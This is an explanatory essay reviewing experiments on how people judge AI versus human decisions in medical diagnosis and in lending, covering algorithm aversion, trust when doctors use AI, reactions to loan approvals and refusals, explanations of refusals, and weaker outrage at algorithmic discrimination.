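The abstract of the 2019 article describes people as "less sensitive" to differences in performance when the provider is automated. That wording doesn't fit the three comparison studies very well. As Pezzo and Beckstead point out, the analysis found no interaction, so a better record raised people's preference about as much for a computer as for a human. People seem to have marked the computer down by a fixed amount for being a machine. This doesn't harm the patient when the two providers are equally good, and it leads to a worse choice only when the machine is slightly better. But these participants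 saw both records side by side, which patients rarely do, and a better record made little difference when Bigman and Gray's participants judged a computer alone.

### When a patient really is a special case

The participants who resisted AI for themselves but not for others can't all have been right about its accuracy, because each of them was one of the "others" to everybody else. If software fails unusual patients, it should fail about the same share of strangers as of participants. An individual may still have a good reason to resist AI only for herself, because she may know that she has a rare condition but not whether a stranger has one.

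Nor does it settle the matter for her that the software is as accurate as a doctor on average. Suppose that each diagnoses 90% of patients correctly. The doctor does equally well with everyone. The software gets 95% right among the nine-tenths of patients whose kind was common in its training data, and 45% right among the remaining tenth:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

A patient from the small group should insist on the doctor, and everyone else should choose the software. A leaflet that calls the two "equally accurate" would be true, but it wouldn't help either kind of patient choose.

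DHInsights (2026), a digital health publication, mentions a real case of this kind from a 2025 literature review, in which AI-supported diagnosis of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, neglected under-represented groups. A patient whose skin tone is rare in a skin cancer app's training images therefore has a specific reason to doubt the app. She would be right to ask how it performs on skin like hers, and to go to a dermatologist if nobody can tell her.

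A patient's worry about being a special case is justified only if three conditions hold. First, the unusual feature has to change how the disease shows itself or what the result means. A rare blood group, for example, doesn't change how a mole looks. Second, the software has to have been trained on too few such cases, or lack the relevant information, as when it scores a scan without a record that the patient had surgery there. Third, the doctor has to judge such cases better than the software does. Doctors learn from the patients they see, so a dermatologist who has treated few people with dark skin may share the software's weakness.

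Patients can't reliably judge whether an AI will be accurate for them from a general feeling of being unique, or from how personal the software seems. Longoni and her co-authors removed the resistance by framing the AI's care as personalised, but that framing alone would not make a system more accurate for anyone. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment that kept an AI's recommendation and evidence the same and varied whether its arguments were tailored to the user's circumstances. Tailoring raised the share of participants who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, but did not detectably change their ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness. It moved participants towards the advice even though their circumstances had not affected what the AI recommended.

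### Seeming to understand doctors

Patients may also prefer doctors because software seems like a black box. That is a reason to prefer doctors only if patients can see how doctors decide. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people mostly can't, and that part of the resistance to AI rests on an *illusion of understanding*, in which people believe they understand how doctors decide better than they do.

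Psychologists typically expose such illusions by asking people to rate how well they understand something, such as a zip, then to explain step by step how it works, and then to rate their understanding again. People who discover that they can't explain it lower their rating, and the size of the drop indicates how much they had overestimated their understanding. Cadario and his colleagues applied this method to medical diagnosis.

 

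When people had to explain how a decision was made, their ratings of their own understanding fell more for a doctor than for an algorithm. Cadario and colleagues also compared how well people felt they understood the decisions with their answers to factual questions. People felt they understood a doctor's decision better than an algorithm's, but they knew similarly little about both.

*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, a study of AI in hospital pharmacies, suggests that patients feel they understand doctors better than algorithms because doctors seem much more similar to them. People work out what others are thinking by projecting their own thoughts onto them, and they do this more with those who seem similar. A patient who hears only "it's nothing to worry about" can imagine how she would have reached that view and take this for the doctor's reasoning, even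 though the doctor may be unable to say how he reached it.

Brief explanations of how an algorithm reaches its diagnosis made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. Cadario and colleagues found that this also worked outside the laboratory, in Google adverts for a skin cancer app. The explanations correct an unfair comparison with doctors, but they leave out how often the algorithm is wrong, which patients still need to know. A short account of how an algorithm compares moles would presumably attract users to an inaccurate app as well as an accurate one.

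Asking for an explanation can still be reasonable despite the illusion. If a patient asks her doctor why he ruled something out, his answer may reveal that he misheard a symptom, which is useful even if the answer is an incomplete account of how he thinks. The experiments undermine the narrower claim that doctors deserve more trust because patients already understand them.

### When the doctor uses AI

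If patients accept AI that only supports a doctor, hospitals can easily get around their resistance. NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* draws this conclusion from the 2019 studies and recommends that physicians verify and endorse the AI's advice. Later experiments are less encouraging.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. They randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of this scenario. One did not mention AI. In another, the doctor did not use it at all, and in the other two, the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" either to a moderate extent or extensively. Participants rated their intention to seek this doctor's help on a five-point scale,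 which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The average was 0.63 when the doctor used no AI and 0.50 when the text did not mention it. It was 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. Comparing the two AI groups with the other two gives a standardised effect of −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to −0.40), or roughly one step on the five-point scale. Trust in the doctor as a professional fell by a similar amount (−0.40), and trust in the doctor as a person fell somewhat less (−0.33). The effect did not differ by party, age, gender or education, although Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to react more strongly.

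The headline effect is partly due to the choice of comparison. A doctor who says he uses no AI scores 0.13 higher than one who doesn't mention it, and the analysis includes that gain in the penalty for using AI. Compared with the doctor who doesn't mention AI, one who reports moderate use scores 0.16 lower, about two-thirds of a step, which is still a large drop for one sentence about a doctor's tools.

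It is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the text named a general-purpose chatbot and gave no information about its accuracy. A reader could sensibly picture a mediocre doctor typing symptoms into ChatGPT and prefer one who does not need to. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgment of a doctor who relies on a tool not built for medicine. They also report a smaller gap among people who use AI often and a larger one among people who claim to know a lot about it, though the second result could easily be due to chance (P = .08).

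Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, studied software for reading images of the eye rather than a chatbot. In two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany, each participant imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the software only highlighted features in the images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the software's output together with the images or only after forming a view of them. The doctor always made the final diagnosis. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the decisions and how much they worried that the provider would ignore their unique circumstances.

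| What the doctor used (second experiment) | Trust in the decisions | Uniqueness neglect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 |
| Highlighted features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 |
| Highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 2.89 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 3.07 |

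Giving AI a supporting role removes the resistance only in some arrangements. Participants' trust in a doctor who used AI fell below their trust in a doctor without it only when the software suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed a view. Software that highlighted features raised trust. Worry about uniqueness neglect also rose only when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images, so people can have this worry about a human doctor if they think the diagnosis came from the software rather than the doctor.

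Participants said in their own words that they worried a tired or hurried doctor would pass on the software's answer without checking it. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) found the same concern in a US survey of 524 people, 81.1% of whom were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI. Asked which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor alone, 26.7% a doctor who then uses AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 7.8% an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews. The sample was not random and was about two-thirds male, so the exact percentages mean little, but the preference for the doctor going first matches the German result. That preference is reasonable if doctors really do defer to software, but patients' fears don't show whether they do.

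The German effects are also modest. The drop from 5.17 to 4.87 is only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the participants, whose average age was about 25, still said they would probably follow the doctor's advice. In the first experiment, the type of support made no significant difference to this willingness. The researchers excluded a third of the people who started the second experiment, mostly for failing to recall how the doctor had used the software. Many real patients would presumably miss that detail too, although including those who failed the recall questions barely changed the second experiment's pattern.

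All four imagined visits ended with a worrying result that called for treatment, and people may follow such advice to be safe, whoever gives it. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* presents five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI than a human when the result was good. The effect was stronger in people who were more anxious about their health. Most people who are screened are healthy, so most results are good. A patient who does not believe the software's all-clear may ask for further tests she does not need.

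*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* found a result between these, in which giving AI a supporting role reduced patients' resistance but did not end it. Even though they knew that AI could reach expert-level accuracy, patients were most willing to see a human doctor, less willing to accept AI-assisted care, and far less willing to accept a fully autonomous system.

### Patients who trust AI too much

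Resistance is far from universal. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), 47.1% of American participants chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. The researchers also varied what participants read about the clinic. A statement that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, which would raise a share of 45% to about 55%. A promise that staff would listen carefully to the patient's lifestyle, values and goals in a 45-minute interview multiplied the odds by 1.27, which would raise 45% to about 51%. Such an interview could give the system information it would otherwise lack, so it addresses uniqueness neglect better than just calling the AI "personalised".

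Qin and colleagues (2025) also identify accuracy and personal attention as the two factors in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies from many fields. They propose that people favour AI when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task does not call for personal treatment, and otherwise favour humans. This explains why the same person may welcome software that spots card fraud but refuse software that diagnoses her. The proposal fits the comparison studies less well, because those participants preferred a more accurate computer even for screening and surgery, where one would expect them to want personal treatment. Accuracy and personal attention may each affect people's choices separately, as they did when Americans chose between the doctor and the AI clinic.

 

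Some patients trust AI too much. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and were similarly willing to act on them. The averages for the low-accuracy answers were slightly higher, but not significantly.

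The participants did not know which answers came from an AI, so the result is not a case of algorithm appreciation. They could not tell good medical advice from bad, and fluent writing probably made up for the errors. The result is therefore compatible with the experiments on resistance, since the same person may mark down an accurate diagnosis labelled "AI" and accept an inaccurate one that is unlabelled. Labelling would make her more cautious about both, which would help protect her from bad advice but also make her less likely to accept good advice.

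Many people now consult AI before they see a doctor. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 adults in China who had done so and surveyed another 546. The interviewees used AI to judge how serious their symptoms were, to prepare questions and to make sense of what the doctor told them. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly were more likely to say the explanations had helped them understand and confirm their doctor's diagnosis. People who said this tended to trust their doctors more.

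Everyone in the survey had chosen to use AI, and the results are correlations, so they can't show that AI increases trust in doctors. The survey also measured "calibrated illness appraisal" by asking people how well AI had helped them judge their symptoms, but nobody checked those judgments against a diagnosis. Given how highly lay people rate inaccurate answers, a satisfied user may have received a convincing wrong one.

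## How applicants react to loan approvals, refusals and errors by a machine

Borrowers seldom choose whether a person or a machine judges their application, whereas patients can often choose between a doctor and an app. How borrowers react to a machine's decision depends on whether they got the loan, whether the decision was correct, and how the bank explains it.

### Approval from a machine

Most managers predicted that customers would react worse to rejection by an algorithm than by a person, but would not mind which of the two accepted them, according to interviews and a survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* In the ten studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) found that customers reacted less positively to acceptance by an algorithm than by a person, while it made less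 difference which of the two rejected them.

Participants applied for something, such as a loan or a membership, and were accepted or rejected. The researchers told them, at random, that either an algorithm or an employee had decided, and then asked what they thought of the company. Accepted applicants viewed the company less favourably when they were told an algorithm had decided. Who had decided mattered less to rejected applicants. Knowledge at Wharton describes rejected customers as "equally unhappy" with both, but the paper's abstract says only that the difference is smaller.

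Yalcin and her colleagues explain this by *self-serving attribution*, the tendency to credit oneself with good results and blame bad ones on something else. Applicants approved by a loan officer can believe that the officer saw something special in them. This is harder to believe when a formula approves them, because, as Yalcin told the Rotterdam School of Management (2022), it reduces them to a number like everyone else. The approval therefore flatters them less, and they feel less warmly towards the bank.

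A refused applicant wants to blame something other than herself, and she can do so whether a person or a model made the decision. She can tell herself that people aren't objective, an excuse that also appears in Visa's *AI's growing role in consumer decision making*, or, presumably, that the model missed what was special about her case. The second excuse resembles uniqueness neglect, except that it comes after the decision. If this explanation is right, an applicant's feeling that the model overlooked something is poor evidence that it did, because she would have found fault with a loan officer too.

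Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, sees an irony in the reaction to approvals. People expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, so an algorithm's approval should be better evidence of an applicant's merits. That is correct if the model is more accurate. But participants were rating the company, and an applicant can like a bank more because someone there approved of them without believing anything false. This preference would cost borrowers money if they accepted a higher interest rate to be approved by a person.

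In another test, applicants to a country club felt about as good about the club when they were accepted by an algorithm presented as a cartoon character called Sam as when they were accepted by a real person called Sam. Telling applicants that an employee was monitoring the algorithm did not have this effect. Giving the algorithm a name and a face doesn't change how carefully the application is judged, so it helps the club more than the applicant.

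When the researchers didn't say who had made the decision, people assumed a human had. A lender can therefore avoid the less positive reaction to machine decisions by not mentioning its model. The Rotterdam School of Management sees this as support for rules that require disclosure.

Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that bank customers generally preferred decisions by loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. This preference is compatible with the results above, since an applicant may want an officer to decide and still be about as annoyed by an officer's refusal as by a model's.

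### The algorithm or the data

Some people who object to a bank's algorithm may mainly dislike the data it uses. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* reports a 2019 experiment on this, which used real money. The team, a British organisation that tests policies, ran it with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised policymakers on data-driven technology.

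Participants playing bankers each chose one of two banks. Bank A judged loan applicants on financial information such as salary, employment and debt, and paid the banker £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information, and paid £6.50. A third participant, the spectator, saw a pair of bankers who had chosen differently and could move money between them without losing any of his own. Moving 75p from Bank B's banker to Bank A's made their earnings equal. Moving more left Bank B's banker with less than Bank A's, which the researchers treated as a punishment. They carried out the decisions of one in five spectators.

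The 1,828 spectators each read one of four descriptions of Bank B. One was neutral. The other three added that the bank's data might be linked to gender or ethnicity, or included social media, so the bank "may end up" offering different amounts of credit to different groups. The researchers then asked them how much they would move if Bank B's predictions were more accurate than Bank A's.

| Description of Bank B | Average moved to Bank A's banker | Share moving more than 75p | Average if Bank B were more accurate |
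|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% | −4p |
| Gender | 62p | 31.8% | 44p |
| Ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% | 46p |
| Social media | 76p | 33.8% | 49p |

All three warnings significantly raised the amount moved, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Women punished Bank B more than men did after the gender warning, but that difference could also be due to chance.

In a short summary of its findings, the Behavioural Insights Team says that people moved "twice as much money" away from banks that used these algorithms. That is about right, but the doubling measures the effect of the warning, because the comparison is with the neutral version of Bank B, which also used an algorithm. The results for the neutral Bank B are little evidence that people object to algorithms as such. In the full report, the team treats the 17.5% who punished that bank as a sign that people dislike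 algorithmic lending. But 28.5% of spectators in the same group moved money the other way, to a banker who already had more, and the average transfer of 28p was too small even to equalise the two bankers' earnings.

The experiment also does not isolate an objection to the data. The gender warning named salary and occupation as examples, and Bank A also used salary and employment. If men and women earn different salaries, Bank A will tend to offer them different amounts of credit too, but its description did not mention this. Spectators may have punished Bank B for an inequality that they would also have found at Bank A if they had thought about it. To separate the possible objections, researchers would have to give a loan officer and an algorithm the same data and attach the same warning to both.

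When spectators were asked to assume that Bank B was more accurate, the average penalty disappeared in the neutral version, but about 70% of it remained in the versions that warned about gender and ethnicity. The question was hypothetical, so no banker lost money because of the answers. Still, many spectators seem to have thought that a bank should not treat men and women differently even if doing so improved its predictions. Better accuracy figures would not refute this moral view.

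Spectators penalised unequal credit much less than tax avoidance. The warnings about unequal credit added 35p to 45p to the amount they moved. When spectators who had read the neutral description imagined that Bank B paid no UK corporation tax, they moved 127p more than they had at first. The tax scenario was hypothetical, which may have made people harsher.

Some people want lenders to leave out sensitive data. In *I think this is fair* (2025), laypeople assessed a credit model. Among the 26 who judged it by its outcomes for different groups, three also wanted to exclude features such as gender and foreign-worker status, which they considered irrelevant. Excluding such features may not help the people it is meant to protect. A model can still infer something about gender from salary and occupation, and in the online loans that Coots and colleagues audited, a model that ignored gender overestimated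 women's risk, which could make their loans more expensive.

### The same predictions from a model and an analyst

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 people in the United States ten loan applicants, each with a predicted chance of repayment. About half the participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and the others read that a "statistical model" had. The researchers changed only this label and kept the data and predictions constant. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the prediction.

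Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the predictor wrongly rated four of those eight as bad risks. This was a poor record under either label, because predicting that everyone would repay would have been right eight times, and the predictor was right only six times.

At the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every question. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how well they understood the predictions and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use the predictor. Before the first error, ratings of the model and the analyst did not differ significantly. After it, both ratings fell, but the model's fell further.

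This helps reconcile the experiment with the studies by Yalcin and her colleagues. Their applicants learned that they had been unsuccessful, but not that the decision was wrong, whereas Mok's participants were onlookers who could see each mistake. Whether a person or a machine decided seems to matter more once people know that a refusal would be an error.

The researchers also varied which applicants the errors affected. In the unbiased version, the predictor wrongly rated two men and two women as bad risks. In the biased version, it wrongly rated all four women who repaid as bad risks, but none of the men. After the first biased error, the model's ratings fell more than the analyst's on all four measures, with gaps from 0.43 standard deviations for fairness to 0.85 for understanding. After the first unbiased error, the gaps were between 0.11 and 0.35 and not significant.

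A single error can't establish a pattern of bias, however, and each comparison was between only about 45 people who saw the model and 45 who saw the analyst. The evidence that bias itself widens the gap is therefore weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. Participants' comments do point the same way. Of the 34 comments on the model that the researchers could classify, eight mentioned unfairness, compared with four of 44 on the analyst. Two people who had watched the analyst rate every woman as a bad risk even called the analyst fair. (These are judgments of fairness, whereas the algorithmic outrage deficit concerns anger.)

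Participants' harsher reaction to the model may be partly reasonable. A model repeats its error in every case until someone changes it, which is a reason not to want one's bank to use it. But participants also rated the same ten predictions as less accurate when they were labeled as a model's. The risk of repeated errors doesn't justify that lower rating, so the label did distort their judgment.

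### Why an error counts for more

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a study of how people react when an algorithm makes mistakes. Participants first saw forecasts by a statistical model, by a person, by both or by neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. After seeing the model make mistakes, they gave too little weight to the fact that the person made more.

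*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which participants made 14 forecasts for a hospital, such as how long operations would take. They received good advice for the first five forecasts, then all received the same bad advice on the sixth. After that, they reduced their use of the advice more if it came from a computer than if it came from a person.

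The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes, so a machine's mistake surprises them more. Expecting perfection is much more reasonable for a calculator than for a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan, because nobody can predict from an application which borrowers will lose their jobs or fall ill. Even the best possible credit model would sometimes refuse people who would have repaid.

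Renier and her colleagues asked about a wider range of reactions. Their participants, from Britain, Ireland and the United States, read that either a human or an algorithm had wrongly rejected a man named John for a mortgage or a job. The main analysis covered 709 people, who answered on scales from 1 to 5.

| Reaction to the error | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
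| Negative feelings about the outcome | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame for the decider | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Forgiveness for the decider | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| The decider is accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Train the human / improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the human / stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |
| Keep using the company | 2.83 | 2.80 |

All the differences except the last were significant. They were similar for mortgages and jobs, and barely changed with how serious the consequences were for John.

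Participants found the algorithm's error less acceptable than a human's but blamed the algorithm less, so the results do not fit a general dislike of machines. They also forgave the algorithm less, perhaps because people see little point in forgiving something they don't hold at fault. Renier and her colleagues conclude that people reserve reactions such as blame and forgiveness mostly for humans.

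The largest gap, between stopping the use of an algorithm and firing a person, is weak evidence of bias. People can reasonably demand more evidence before firing someone, because a fired person loses their income, while switching off a program doesn't harm it. The gap in acceptability better measures how people judge the error itself, and it was only about a fifth of a point.

The study also casts some doubt on the idea that high expectations explain the harsher reaction. Some participants read that the algorithm typically performed better than humans, and others that it performed equally well. If high expectations make errors less acceptable, those who read that it was only as good as a human should have been more lenient, but there was no significant difference between the two groups. (One line in a short story may not be enough to change what people expect of computers.)

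Participants were no less willing to use a company when its algorithm, rather than its employee, had rejected John. Applicants who rated companies after a rejection also cared less about who had decided. A lender that tracked only customer retention could therefore miss that people found its model's errors less acceptable.

### What an explanation of a refusal changes

Xu and Qi found that customers accepted loan decisions by algorithms more readily when the process seemed easier to understand. This does not mean that more information would increase acceptance. Mok's participants had the same information about the model's predictions as about the analyst's, but said they understood the model's less well. Some people may call a decision unclear because they already dislike its source.

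Explanations can make a refusal easier to accept. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes a field experiment on 16,399 purchases that an online platform blocked. The algorithm checked whether buyers had enough money in their accounts, but sometimes gave trusted customers what amounted to a small loan by letting them buy anyway, on the assumption that they would top up. The standard message gave "customer-related issues" as the reason for the block. For one blocked purchase in seven, the company added that the policy was meant to protect customers' financial well-being.

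Every customer who received only the standard message contacted customer support. Those who received the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, and support staff closed their inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. The extra sentence gave the purpose of the rule but did not explain why the algorithm had blocked the customer's own purchase. Any comfort customers took from it did not help them fix the problem.

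In later online experiments, people took a visual test and learned that they had failed. When they couldn't retake it, an explanation of the test's purpose satisfied them as much as an explanation of what they had done wrong. When they could, those who were told what they had done wrong were more satisfied and more likely to try again. Refused borrowers can often apply again, so an explanation of what went wrong is more useful to them.

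How satisfied people feel is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. In one of these experiments, participants had to answer extra questions without pay. Even those told that the researchers had singled them out to exploit their labour further were more satisfied than those given no explanation. In another, the least satisfying explanation was that they had been selected by a complicated "black-box" algorithm nobody could explain. A company that admits using such an algorithm may annoy its customers more than one that offers a pleasant sentence about its aims.

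A more useful explanation for a borrower is a *counterfactual*, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as having more savings. But *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that a counterfactual can be formally correct and still mislead. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with €500 in savings. She saves €600 and applies again. If the model's decisions change erratically between similar applications, it may refuse her again, which she could not have known from the explanation. The paper proposes that lenders attach a card describing how far the advice holds for similar applicants and nearby amounts.

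The advice also has to suit the applicant. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers showed participants loan applications that had been rejected, with different ways to get each approved, and gradually increased the change that one option required. Participants differed in how large a change they would accept, and in which feature. The numerically smallest change may therefore be the wrong one to recommend, since one applicant may find it easier to borrow less and another to raise her income.

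Counterfactuals can also confuse people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with help from an AI. Those given counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those given no explanation, and understood the explanations less well than those shown which features had mattered. However, the participants were acting as lenders, and an applicant who knows her own finances might find advice like "save more" easier to follow.

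A refused applicant may also want to know which changes would be useless. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) includes the case of Cora, a 57-year-old who asks a bank for a loan of $14,318 and is refused. In one version of the feedback, the bank tells her that it would have refused her even if she had asked for only $1,397. The other version adds that this is because of her age. Participants chose which version would be more useful to her, and according to the paper's subtitle, people prefer the fuller kind of explanation. Cora can't become younger, so the added reason would not help her get this loan, but she would learn from it that asking for less is pointless and that she may have grounds for a complaint.

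## Weaker anger at discrimination by an algorithm

If a bank refuses a 57-year-old a loan because of her age, other people seem to feel less moral anger when an algorithm made the decision than when a person did. This weaker anger at discrimination by an algorithm is called the *algorithmic outrage deficit*. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* and tested the idea in eight studies about women applying for technical jobs. They based their stories on a program that Amazon developed to screen CVs, which marked applicants down for phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and says it never used it.

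### A recruiter and an algorithm

In the main story, a software company called AeonTech gets many applications from women but hires almost no women. An audit finds the cause in the first stage of hiring, where each application is rated from one to five stars and only the best-rated ones go to a committee. Half the participants read that an HR specialist gave the stars, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. In both versions, women systematically got fewer stars than men.

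Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the discrimination made them angry, outraged and disgusted. The average was 73.4 when the HR specialist discriminated and 61.1 when the algorithm did, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, which is between small and medium by psychologists' usual standards. Participants were still angry when the algorithm discriminated, with an average well above the middle of the scale.

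The researchers found the same pattern with other stories and other groups of people.

| Who faced discrimination | Participants | Gap in outrage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Women, at AeonTech | 804 | 0.42 |
| Women, judged by Norwegian technology workers | 206 | 0.34 |
| Women, at Amazon | 964, in four groups | 0.28 |
| Women, judged by a US-style online sample | 241 | 0.46 |
| Women, judged by a roughly representative UK sample | 1,503 | 0.26 |
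| A racial group | 122 | 0.80 |
| A racial group | 240 | 0.39 |
| An age group | 241 | 0.34 |

The typical effect is probably much closer to 0.3 than to 0.8, because the largest and most representative sample showed the smallest gap, while the largest gap came from the smallest sample. In the UK sample, the gap was clear among men but only marginal among women. In every study in the table except the one about AeonTech, the "outrage" scores also include ratings of how unjust, immoral or wrong the discrimination was, so they measure more than anger.

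Bigman and colleagues first ran the AeonTech study with 240 people, found no significant gap (p = .098), and then increased the sample to about 800. They also added participants to the Amazon study after a disappointing result. This practice makes a false positive more likely, but they disclosed it, registered the larger samples in advance, and found the gap repeatedly, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

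The Norwegians worked for five companies that supply technology to banks and other firms. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 6.60 at a human recruiter and 6.16 at an algorithm. The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI and absent among those who said they knew little, which counts against the idea that people are less angry at algorithms because they don't understand them. There is no sign that weaker anger made the workers demand less of the company. They wanted a public apology, an internal audit and more hiring of women about as much when an algorithm discriminated as when a human did, though with only 155 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest difference.

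Algorithms also got less praise. In another study, participants read about two companies that were among the best in their industry for gender equality. They rated the company that used an algorithm 41.9 out of 100 for praise, reward and their own satisfaction, and the one that used a human recruiter 50.8. However, the story attributed the equality to a recruiter or algorithm that "systematically" rated women more highly than men, which some participants may have seen as discrimination against men. The algorithm's lower score therefore may not reflect how people react when software makes hiring fairer.

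### Why the motive matters

Bigman and colleagues argue that people get angry at discrimination largely because they see prejudice behind it. Since people see machines as barely able to feel, they find it harder to believe that one dislikes women. In the AeonTech study, participants rated how far the decider was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The HR specialist averaged 74.7 and the algorithm 59.4. (So they saw less prejudice in the algorithm, but still a good deal of it.)

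In a mediation analysis, this difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole 12-point gap in outrage. The result held when the researchers controlled for whether participants thought the decider had intended not to hire women. Intention is distinct from motive, since a recruiter can intentionally mark women down because he thinks they will soon leave, even if he has nothing against them.

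Because mediation analysis does not prove causation, the researchers also varied the motive. Some participants read that the Amazon algorithm came from a company founded and run by men, with a reputation for hostility to women and higher pay for men. Others read that it came from a company founded and run by women, with equal numbers of male and female programmers and equal pay.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
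|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The deficit in anger disappeared when the programmers seemed sexist. Participants may have reasonably suspected that such a company had built its attitudes into the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have been angry about how the company treated its own staff. Either way, people were less angry when the egalitarian company's algorithm turned women down, even though those women lost the same jobs.

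Another experiment fits the account less well. Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as human-like, with its own tastes and opinions. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 out of 100, a difference nearly as large as the one between the algorithm and the HR specialist at AeonTech, but outrage stayed at 52. They suggest that a human-like machine also seems easier to forgive, and that this cancelled the effect on outrage. They may be right, but they had predicted that outrage would rise. The study of the programmers is better evidence that motive matters.

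The researchers explicitly decline to call the deficit irrational or a bias, and it is easy to defend being less angry at a decider with less malice. Another of their results looks more like a mistake. Participants rated how far the decider had discriminated against women and had treated men and women differently. The average was 80.2 for the algorithm and 89.1 for the HR specialist, although in the story both had systematically given women lower ratings. "Discriminated" may suggest a motive to some people, but whether the decider treated men and women differently is a plain question of fact.

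### A lender that means no harm

Whether unequal lending by a credit model is less wrong than unequal lending by a prejudiced person depends on which part of the wrong one considers. People may conclude that it is less wrong because they believe that prejudice makes discrimination worse and that a model has no prejudice.

Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, so B's approval rate is 70% of A's. If 1,000 people from each group apply, 180 fewer people from B get a loan. The model does not use group membership, and nobody at the bank wanted this result.

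The ratio alone does not show why the approval rates differ. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 3%, and 520 applicants from group B qualify. The model refuses 100 of them because it overestimates their risk, but it judges everyone else correctly. It therefore approves 180 fewer people from group B than from group A, 100 because of errors and 80 because of a real difference in risk, perhaps because people in group B earn less. Correcting the errors would raise the ratio to 0.52 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.87.

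The 100 people each lost a loan they qualified for. They would have lost the same loans if a loan officer had refused them because he despised their group. He would also have insulted them, and he might resist correction or find other ways to hurt them. These are good reasons to be angrier at him, so the inference is right about the contempt but not about the loss, which is just as large when nobody intended it.

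The 80 people are a harder case. Some people hold that groups should be approved for loans at equal rates, a standard that computer scientists call *demographic parity*. The bank could meet it here only by lending to people above its risk limit or refusing people below it. Whether it should do so depends on how much of the difference in risk comes from past injustice and who ought to pay for that, and here too the bank's motive does not settle the question.

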